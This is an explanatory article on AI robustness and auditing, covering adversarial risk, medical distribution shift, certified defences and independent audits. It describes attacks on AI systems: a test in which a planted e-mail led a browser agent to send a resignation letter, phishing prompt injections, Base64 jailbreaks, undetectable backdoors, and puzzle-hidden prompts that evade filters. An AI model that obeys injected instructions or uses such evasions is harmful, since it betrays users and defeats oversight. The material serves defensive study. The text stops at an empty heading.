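# Robustness of AI systems to attack and to new settings, and independent auditing as a way to assure it

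## What robustness, assurance and auditing mean

Robustness, in machine learning, is the degree to which a system keeps working as intended when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its developers prepared for. An attacker may try to make the system fail by choosing its inputs or tampering with the data it learns from. The system can also fail without any interference when people use it in a setting unlike the one where its developers built and tested it. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim about a system, and the word also refers to the work of producing evidence for that claim. One way to gain that confidence is an audit, in which a qualified examiner reviews an organisation's records, technology and claims and reports on whether they are sound.

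A deliberate attack can arrive by e-mail. Browser agents are programs, built on language models, that read web pages and then click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI's own attacking program planted an e-mail in the user's inbox with an order to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the planted e-mail, treated its text as an instruction, and sent the resignation. OpenAI used the result to harden the agent. Similar e-mails also circulate outside tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing messages with hidden instructions for the AI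 assistants that summarise people's inboxes, though Barracuda gave no figure for how common they are.

A medical model can fail at a new hospital even when no one attacks it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took models trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from elsewhere. One model flagged 42.4% of the NIH X-rays that showed edema, which is fluid in the lungs, but only 0.8% of those in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford's hospital. The model could still tell CheXpert images with edema from those without fairly well. It gave a randomly chosen X-ray with edema a higher score than a randomly chosen one without edema more than 82% of the time (this probability is called the AUROC). The problem was the cut-off score above which the model flags an X-ray. The researchers had set it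 using NIH data, and nearly every case of edema at the new hospital scored below it.

Sometimes the ranking also gets worse. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model the researchers tried did worse on images from outside sources, and their AUROC for predicting malignancy fell by 0.12 on average.

### Attacks by goal, knowledge and means

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a system produce an output that its developer or user does not want. Useful analysis of such inputs requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

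*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes four goals an attacker may have (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), to make it give outputs that are wrong or serve the attacker (integrity), or to extract private data or details of the model (privacy). With systems that generate text or images, an attacker may also want help that the developer has tried to block (misuse). Some attackers know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, while others know only what an ordinary user sees. They attack through whatever they can reach, which may be the training data, the model's parameters or source code, the inputs at the time of use, a web page that the system will read, or only the box where users type.

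Evasion, the oldest and most studied attack, alters a system's inputs at the time of use. The attacker starts with a normal input and searches for an alteration that changes the system's answer, usually under a limit on how large or visible the alteration may be. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain about. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which relied on simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

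Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to poison them without breaking into anything, by buying a few of the domains and replacing what the pages contain. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, which the attacker later puts into an input. The attacker therefore needs control of both the training data and the later input, which is more than the other attacks here require.

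A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The attacker is a user with no special access. Some jailbreaks work on only one request, while a universal jailbreak works across many. Some jailbreaks put the request in an obscure language or an encoding such as Base64. The model may have learned the language or encoding in general training but not seen it in safety training, so it can interpret the request but does not refuse it. As in the hospital case, the model fails in a new setting, but here an attacker chose the setting.

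In indirect prompt injection, the attack in the Atlas test, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the user's AI agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent, only control of something it will read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing in the design marks the user's request as an instruction and the e-mail as data.

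Their taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. That is reasonable for a document about attacks, but an examiner who checked only for what it covers would miss the X-ray model's problem.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for such weaknesses, by hand or with programs. A red team's attacks are adaptive if the team designs them with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which depends on whether they count attempts or tasks. If a red team makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and succeeds exactly once on every task, its attack success rate is 10% of attempts and 100% of tasks.

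### The two risks in symbols

Write f for the system, x for an input, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a number for how bad an answer is (in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right). Let P be the source of the data that the developers built and tested on. An ordinary test score estimates the average loss on inputs from P:

Risk(f; P) = E_P [ L(f(x), y) ]

Now add an attacker. Let A(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker is able to turn x. Adversarial risk is

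AdvRisk(f; P, A) = E_P [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

In words: take each input, let the attacker pick the allowed change that does the most damage, and average the losses that result.

For a new setting no maximum is needed. Distribution shift means a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. If Q is the new source, the risk under shift is the average loss on inputs from Q:

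Risk(f; Q) = E_Q [ L(f(x), y) ]

A specifies most of the threat model. For a doctored photograph, A(x) might be every image that differs from x by too little for a person to notice. In the inbox example, A(x) keeps the user's request fixed and lets the attacker write anything in one message. For a jailbreak, it contains every phrasing of the same forbidden request. These sets of text are enormous and hard to describe, which is part of why tools built for images are hard to use on language models. L represents the attacker's goal and can be defined to count only the errors that the attacker wants. The formula leaves out the attacker's knowledge because the maximum assumes an attacker who always finds the worst change. A real attacker may miss it, so a failed attack is weak evidence that adversarial risk is low. Data poisoning needs a different formula because the attacker changes f itself.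 In that formula, the maximum moves outside the average and is taken over the training sets that the attacker could have produced.

Adversarial risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, provided that A(x) includes x itself. Risk under shift can be higher or lower than ordinary risk. The NIH-trained model that missed nearly all the edema at CheXpert ranked images better on another outside collection, VinDr-CXR, than on NIH images. Its average AUROC on the ten findings that NIH and VinDr-CXR share rose from 0.829 to 0.893. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* gives VinDr-CXR's cleaner labels as the likely reason.

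The formula also leaves out why Q differs from P. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses an imaginary sepsis model, which works where its developers built it but fails at another hospital, to illustrate that a statistical description of the difference can leave its cause unclear. Data can also shift while the model and the health service stay the same. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model to predict which chronic patients would be admitted to hospital. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a drift in the values of one blood test, which investigators traced to a new testing kit that Clalit had adopted that March.

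### A model with ten patients

An invented example shows how poorly an average score measures the risk from attacks or new settings. A model flags a patient as ill if a single scan reading is 50 or more. An attacker can move any reading by up to 5 points in either direction and wants to cause wrong answers of any kind. At a second hospital, the scanner reads 8 points lower for every patient.

| Patient | Ill? | Reading | Model's answer | After the worst change of up to 5 | Reading at second hospital | Answer there |
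|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 10 | right | right | 2 | right |
| 2 | no | 20 | right | right | 12 | right |
| 3 | no | 46 | right | wrong | 38 | right |
| 4 | no | 47 | right | wrong | 39 | right |
| 5 | no | 51 | wrong | wrong | 43 | right |
| 6 | yes | 52 | right | wrong | 44 | wrong |
| 7 | yes | 53 | right | wrong | 45 | wrong |
| 8 | yes | 54 | right | wrong | 46 | wrong |
| 9 | yes | 57 | right | right | 49 | wrong |
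| 10 | yes | 80 | right | right | 72 | right |

The model gets nine out of ten patients right, so its ordinary risk is 0.1. Its adversarial risk is 0.6, and its risk at the second hospital is 0.4. All four errors at the second hospital are ill patients whom the model misses. Every ill patient still has a higher reading than every healthy one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 at both hospitals. The edema result shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

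The two problems also need different remedies. If the second hospital lowers the cut-off from 50 to 42, it again gets nine out of ten right, but the attacker with 5 points to use can still spoil six.

Much stronger systems show the same gap between average and worst-case performance. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games, and that training this opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

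### Who checks, and what they check

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests in an internal test. An auditor could check the logs to see whether the test took place and the count is right, or could give the chatbot new requests and see how it responds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls checking the claim "verification", taking a new measurement "evaluation", and either or both "assessment". The distinction matters because a chatbot could have refused 98 requests in the test, as claimed, and still give in to the first competent jailbreak.

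Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The level of assurance depends on the auditor's effort and access, and they propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express it. A developer may also set out its claims and evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

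Certification is a formal statement, normally made after an assessment, that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Accreditation is confirmation by an authorised body that an auditor or certifier is competent. Accreditation for auditors of the most advanced AI developers is still a proposal. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are also still a proposal. They would be private bodies, recognised by a government, that check AI systems or developers against set standards.

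People in product testing also sort assessments by who carries them out. The developer carries out a first-party assessment. A customer, who has a stake in the result, carries out a second-party assessment, as when a hospital tries out an X-ray model before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of both, and in a third-party audit such an assessor examines the system against stated claims or standards. Usage varies, however, and *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021) uses "third party" for the end user, who can only query the system.

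Independence is separate from access. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditors partly because a company's own assessors lack credibility, even though they have the access that more credible outsiders often lack.

### Black-box and white-box access

Someone with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Someone with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and internal workings. Gray-box access falls between the two, such as when someone knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

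In the ten-patient example, a white-box attacker can see that the cut-off is 50 and work out which patients' readings are close enough to attack. A black-box attacker has to find the cut-off by trial. If readings are whole numbers from 0 to 100, seven well-chosen queries are enough, because each one halves the range where the cut-off could lie. Real models have millions of such boundaries or more, so the search takes more queries, but Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box techniques typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also build a substitute model, use full access to it to work out an attack, and then try that attack on the target, where it often works too.

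Withholding the weights slows attackers down without stopping them, and it slows honest testers too. OpenAI says its in-house attacking program has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning after each attempt, which the company does not show to users. An assessor limited to black-box queries has less information for finding the same faults, so finding none is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be from an assessor with white-box access.

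An audit of a whole company can examine more than a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also list training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. One way to examine these is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff.

### Naming the attacker or the setting

Adversarial risk can be calculated only once A is specified as well as f, and risk under shift only once Q is. The same ten-patient model has an adversarial risk of 0.1 if the attacker can move readings by 1 point, 0.6 at 5 points and 0.7 at 10. If an attacker who can move readings by 5 points only wants ill patients to be missed, the model makes four errors rather than six.

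Published robustness results also depend on the kind and size of change considered. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size alters the output. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, then a leading method for certifying image classifiers, achieved 77.8% certified accuracy at one size of change and 54.6% when the allowed change was three times as large, though still too small for a person to see. Making a model more resistant to one kind of change can also make it less resistant to another, so a developer who chooses the threat model partly chooses which attacks will work.

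Chen suggested grading robustness in levels, with robustness to distribution shift at the bottom, then to a single threat model, then to several, and at the top robustness without restriction. A model that reaches one level does not necessarily meet the levels below it, as Patient 9 in the table shows. The attacker can move this patient's reading of 57 only to 52, so the model still detects the illness, but the second hospital's scanner gives 49 and the model misses it. Resistance to an attack of one size does not protect against an ordinary difference between machines if that difference is larger or of another kind.

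A claim that a model is "robust" needs to specify which changes or settings it covers and how well the model performs under them. It might state that the model's answers stay the same under any change of up to 5 points to the reading, or that its error rate stays below 10% at a named hospital with a named scanner. Each kind of evidence also applies only to particular changes or conditions. A proof covers only the changes included in A, and an attack experiment covers only the attackers who tried, with the access and time they had. A hospital's records cover only that hospital, in those years, with the testing kit it was using.

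## What can be proved about robustness, and what cannot

Proving that a system is robust requires showing that no change in A(x) alters its answer, including changes nobody has thought to try. This takes an exact description of A(x), which is fairly easy to give for images. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. A(x) can then be every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x.

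That set is far too large to search. By 2019, methods that settle the question exactly worked only on neural networks of up to moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used randomised smoothing, which works with a network of any size because the guarantee applies to the network's most common answer across noisy copies of the image, not to the network itself.

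### Certifying an image classifier with noise

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier f on every copy and take the most common answer. This vote is a new classifier, g.
3. From the counts, work out pA, a lower bound on the probability that f gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other answer.
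4. Compute R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). For every image closer to x than R, g gives the same answer as it gives for x.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below 2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by less than that cannot change the vote.

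The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker shifts an image by a small distance d, the distribution of its noisy copies changes only slightly, which limits how much the winning answer's share of the votes can fall. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, which leaves the winning answer with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, the share is still at least 91% after a shift of 0.5 and at least 63% after a shift of 1.0, and this guaranteed minimum reaches 50% at a shift of 1.16. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, so any improvement has to come from a better f or from extra information about it.

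The true probabilities are unknown, so they have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. The number of copies limits the radius that the method can certify. If σ = 0.5 and all copies get the same answer, the largest certifiable radius at that confidence is 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000.

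The theorem is useful to auditors because it assumes nothing about f, so they only need to be able to query it. But certification was slow, taking 110 seconds on 2019 hardware for one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The certificate also applies only to g, so the auditor must check that the developer actually deploys the vote and not the bare network. An attacker can still push the vote close to a tie, which makes a careful implementation abstain. This doesn't produce a wrong answer, but it can stop the system from working.

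Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certificate of the stated radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74% and 64% at those radii, and 56% at 1.5. These figures are much higher than those from 2019 but similar to the DensePure results that FAR.AI quoted in 2023, so progress since then looks slow.

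*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher figures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. It reports 84.3% at a distance of 0.5 and 82.0% at 1.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 59.4%. It measures distance by adding up the sizes of the pixel changes without squaring them (the ℓ1 distance), so these numbers are not comparable with the ImageNet ones. It also replaces the model near each image with a linear approximation. An auditor would want a bound on that approximation's error before calling the result a proof.

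More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, the classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of unaltered ImageNet images right, and the one with σ = 1.0 got 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this tradeoff by choosing the noise level separately for each image, because no single level works well at both small and large radii.

Even a good certificate covers very few of the changes an attacker might make to a photograph. A distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The stickers that fooled road-sign classifiers would almost certainly exceed that distance.

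### Text and agents

A small enough change to an image guarantees that it still shows the same thing, but no measure of distance between texts gives that guarantee. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Someone writing a jailbreak or a planted e-mail also has no original text to stay close to. The vote is also hard to apply to language models and agents. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but two replies from a language model may differ in every word and still give the same help, and there is no standard way to count an agent's long series of actions as votes.

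Researchers have nonetheless tried to prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a chatbot defence that randomly changes characters in many copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula, called a certificate, for the probability that the defence holds. The formula assumes that the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this is rarely true in practice. In its tests of two kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption, under which the attack still succeeds with some small probability ε. Under either assumption, the guarantee covers only attacks that character changes disrupt in the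 assumed way, and a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story may survive many such changes.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid that assumption by counting how many units of the input the attacker changes. Their method hides random parts of the prompt in each of many copies and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. In an invented example, the prompt has 100 words and each copy shows the model only 10 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces 6 words, 52% of the copies contain none of the replaced words, so a model that would have refused every copy of the original prompt still refuses a majority. If the attacker replaces 7 words, only 47% of the copies are unaffected and the guarantee no longer holds.

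Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3, an open-weight language model from Meta, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is an experimental result against particular attacks, separate from the certificate. A paraphrase replaces nearly every word, so it falls outside any radius that this kind of scheme can certify.

### A bound for new settings

Proofs about distribution shift face a different obstacle. Ordinary statistical guarantees on a test score assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and in a new hospital they do not. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that allows for the difference. In the form that *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives, and in the notation of the last section, it is

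Risk(f; Q) ≤ Risk(f; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here f belongs to a family H of models that the developer could have chosen. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on data from P and how often they disagree on data from Q. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of error on P and error on Q that any model in H can achieve, so it is small only if a single model would do well on both.

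The ten-patient model from the last section illustrates the terms. Let H be all possible cut-offs on the scan reading. The error at the first hospital is 0.1. Two models with cut-offs of 50 and 60 disagree about five of the ten patients at the first hospital (those with readings from 51 to 57) and none at the second. No other pair gives a larger difference between the hospitals, so ½d is 0.5. The best single cut-off for the two hospitals together is 44, which makes three mistakes at the first and none at the second, so λ is 0.3. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is correct but nearly useless, since the true error at the second hospital is 0.4.

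An auditor can measure the error at the first hospital with the developer's labelled data. Estimating the divergence requires scans from the second hospital but not their diagnoses, because it depends only on where models disagree with each other. Computing λ does require those diagnoses, and even with them it is usually intractable for most practical families of models, as *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes. That paper replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules in the two settings, which is easier to interpret but also depends on labels from the new setting.

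Developers often assume that λ is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues as saying that if λ is large, "there is no classifier that performs well on both" settings, so training on the old one cannot help. Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data whether λ is small. At the second hospital, the ten-patient model flags only the patient with a reading of 72. It makes no mistakes if that patient is the only one who is ill, but gets all ten wrong if that patient is the only one who is well. The readings, and so the divergence, are the same in both cases.

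An auditor who has diagnoses from the new hospital hardly needs the bound. A random sample of 185 labelled cases is enough to estimate the error rate there to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any model and any shift (by Hoeffding's inequality). So for distribution shift, the practical limit is mostly the cost of getting labels, and of getting new ones when the setting changes.

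### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of the negative results proves that there is some system that an auditor with certain powers cannot check, but leaves open how many real systems are like it. Similarly, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, yet engineers still prove that particular programs stop.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering a few minor details. The company could then sell this as a service. Unlike an outsider who poisons training data, the attacker here is the developer and controls all of the training.

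Their most general construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a key. Roughly, the altered model checks whether some unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help a tester make new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by the customer.

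If digital signatures are secure, no amount of black-box testing can show that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. This result does not extend to auditors who can read the weights, who might well notice the components that check signatures.

The proofs are much narrower for white-box auditors. Goldwasser and colleagues cover two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some lattice problems that modern cryptography also relies on.

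*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to networks with many layers and strengthens it in one respect. Its honest and backdoored models have the same statistical distribution, up to a small error, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell them apart. The backdoor's key is a fixed pattern that its holder can add to any input, changing the input a lot while leaving the output almost the same. The result requires that the first layer compress the input with random numbers that training never changes, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. Each condition has some precedent in practice, but the large language models that most people would want audited do not meet all three.

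Bogdanov and colleagues also found a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions: an attacker without the key can find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. An auditor cannot detect the backdoor, but it makes the model no easier to fool. They report that other researchers have extended white-box backdoors to a class of language models. That extension relies on a cryptographic tool that is still far too inefficient for practical use and would also have to be present in models without a backdoor.

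Randomised smoothing can certify a model that contains a backdoor, because the certificate only guarantees that the vote stays the same near x. A dishonest developer who wants one applicant approved can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that application. The vote there is then wrong but stable, so the certificate is still valid. If the backdoor relies on small alterations to the input, smoothing with enough noise can mask them, but the auditor has to know how small they are. A developer who knows what noise the auditor will use can choose larger alterations.

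### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a method that cleans a model's answers without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (so that totals wrap round, as on a clock) and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. The u cancels, and each of the three additions involves random-looking numbers, so an attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for x + y gains nothing. The chance that at least one of the three additions is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the procedure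 with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as one likes.

When the correct answers lie close to a linear function, the cleaning procedure picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, gets the model's answers at those points, and extrapolates to the input. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The attacker can choose the input but not the random points, and a model that is accurate on average is right about most of those points. The method needs only black-box access and no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more labelled cases as the number of features grows. However, the basic version may increase errors by a factor proportional to the number of features.

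The guarantee holds even if the developer is dishonest, and the auditor can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample. But the guarantee depends on the problem being simple. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for problems whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good answers to a chatbot's users have any such structure.

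An auditor with access to training could block the 2022 white-box backdoors, which depend on tampered random numbers, by supplying those numbers and checking that the developer ran the agreed algorithm with them. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation ran as agreed, but they require considerably more computation than the original task. They work best when the developer only rents out computing power. If the developer also designs the training method, as leading AI companies do, the auditor has no agreed algorithm to check against.

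### Filters outside the model

Many chatbots have a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that an efficient filter does not always exist.

Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Take n = 77, start from 2, and let t be 1,000. A solver has to square 1,000 times, but whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and this allows a shortcut that needs only four squarings to reach the answer, 9. (Anyone can factor 77. Real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits.)

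The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt by using the puzzle's digits to determine the random choices made in writing the text. A model built for the purpose recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

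The theorem requires a filter substantially weaker than the model, which is realistic because developers want cheap filters. It also requires a model that unpacks and obeys such prompts, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived flaws have become real ones before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that people had regarded as theoretical. That is a good reason to look for such behaviour in real models, but it doesn't show that they have it. The Base64 jailbreaks described earlier work in a similar but cruder way, since they also depend on a model decoding something that its safeguards miss.

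The paper's result on output filters holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is very hard to recognise, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only once someone carries it out. Where harmful replies are easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. Another theorem extends the limits on prompt filters to filters that rewrite prompts, provided the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

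An auditor therefore can't turn a filter's test results into a guarantee about all possible prompts, but several other kinds of check remain possible. The prompt-filter theorem assumes a filter without full access to the model's weights and design, so it does not cover monitors that read the model's internal workings. Its time limit also does not apply to an auditor who reviews saved conversations afterwards and can use more computation on each one than the model did. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. That goes well beyond the theorems, which concern what some filters cannot do for some models.

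### Training that makes bad behaviour rare

Developers also train the model itself to refuse. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that such training fails against a determined user if it makes bad behaviour rare without removing it.

They describe a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. A prompt shifts the balance. If the user writes sentences typical of the bad part, each one is evidence that the text comes from it, and the model's continuation changes accordingly. Let β be the least evidence that a sentence supplies on average, measured as a logarithm. Then a prompt of

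(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, with β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences suffice. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, as does generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to outweigh those too.

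Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a small chatbot by current standards. They could not extract its bad part, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as prompts. For the behaviour they called agreeableness, their estimates implied that the model would give way after about three sentences, and it did. β was five times larger in the chatbot than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that the training may have made the bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

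The weak point in the argument is its assumption about the mixture. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem requires a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part at any text length. The evidence that real models are like this comes from a proxy tested on an old model. It concerns the attitudes the model expresses, which may be easier to elicit than competent help with a dangerous task. The theorem also does not apply if training removes the behaviour entirely (α = 0), or if the developer keeps prompts shorter than the required length. It does not cover safeguards that alter the model's internal activity while it runs.

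If the mixture picture is roughly right, ordinary testing is a poor guide to what attackers can do. A million replies without a single failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about three in a million. With α at that level and the same β and ε as before, two sentences would be enough to misalign the model. An auditor would learn more by writing prompts designed to produce a specific behaviour and recording how long they must be to work.

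## Attack experiments and why defences that passed their first tests failed later ones

Where no proof is available, researchers test a system by attacking it. Work on evading spam filters goes back to at least 2004, but the subject grew quickly after 2013. That year, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give wrong answers.

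An invented example shows how such small changes add up. An image in CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each number by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.017. If the attacker instead raises every number with a positive weight and lowers the rest, the total moves by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

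To attack a real network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how much making each pixel slightly brighter would change the loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that even where a model is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### Training on attacks

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand the worst allowed change to each image. They wrote this as a min-max problem:

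min over θ of E_P [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the expression after "min over θ of" is the adversarial risk defined earlier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
2. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it has moved further than the limit. Repeat this several times.
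3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

This method, called adversarial training, takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training when step 2 runs for ten rounds. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the search in step 2 may miss the worst change. But it runs a new attack against the current weights each time, so the network can't simply learn to resist a fixed collection of altered images.

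### Defences that hid the gradient

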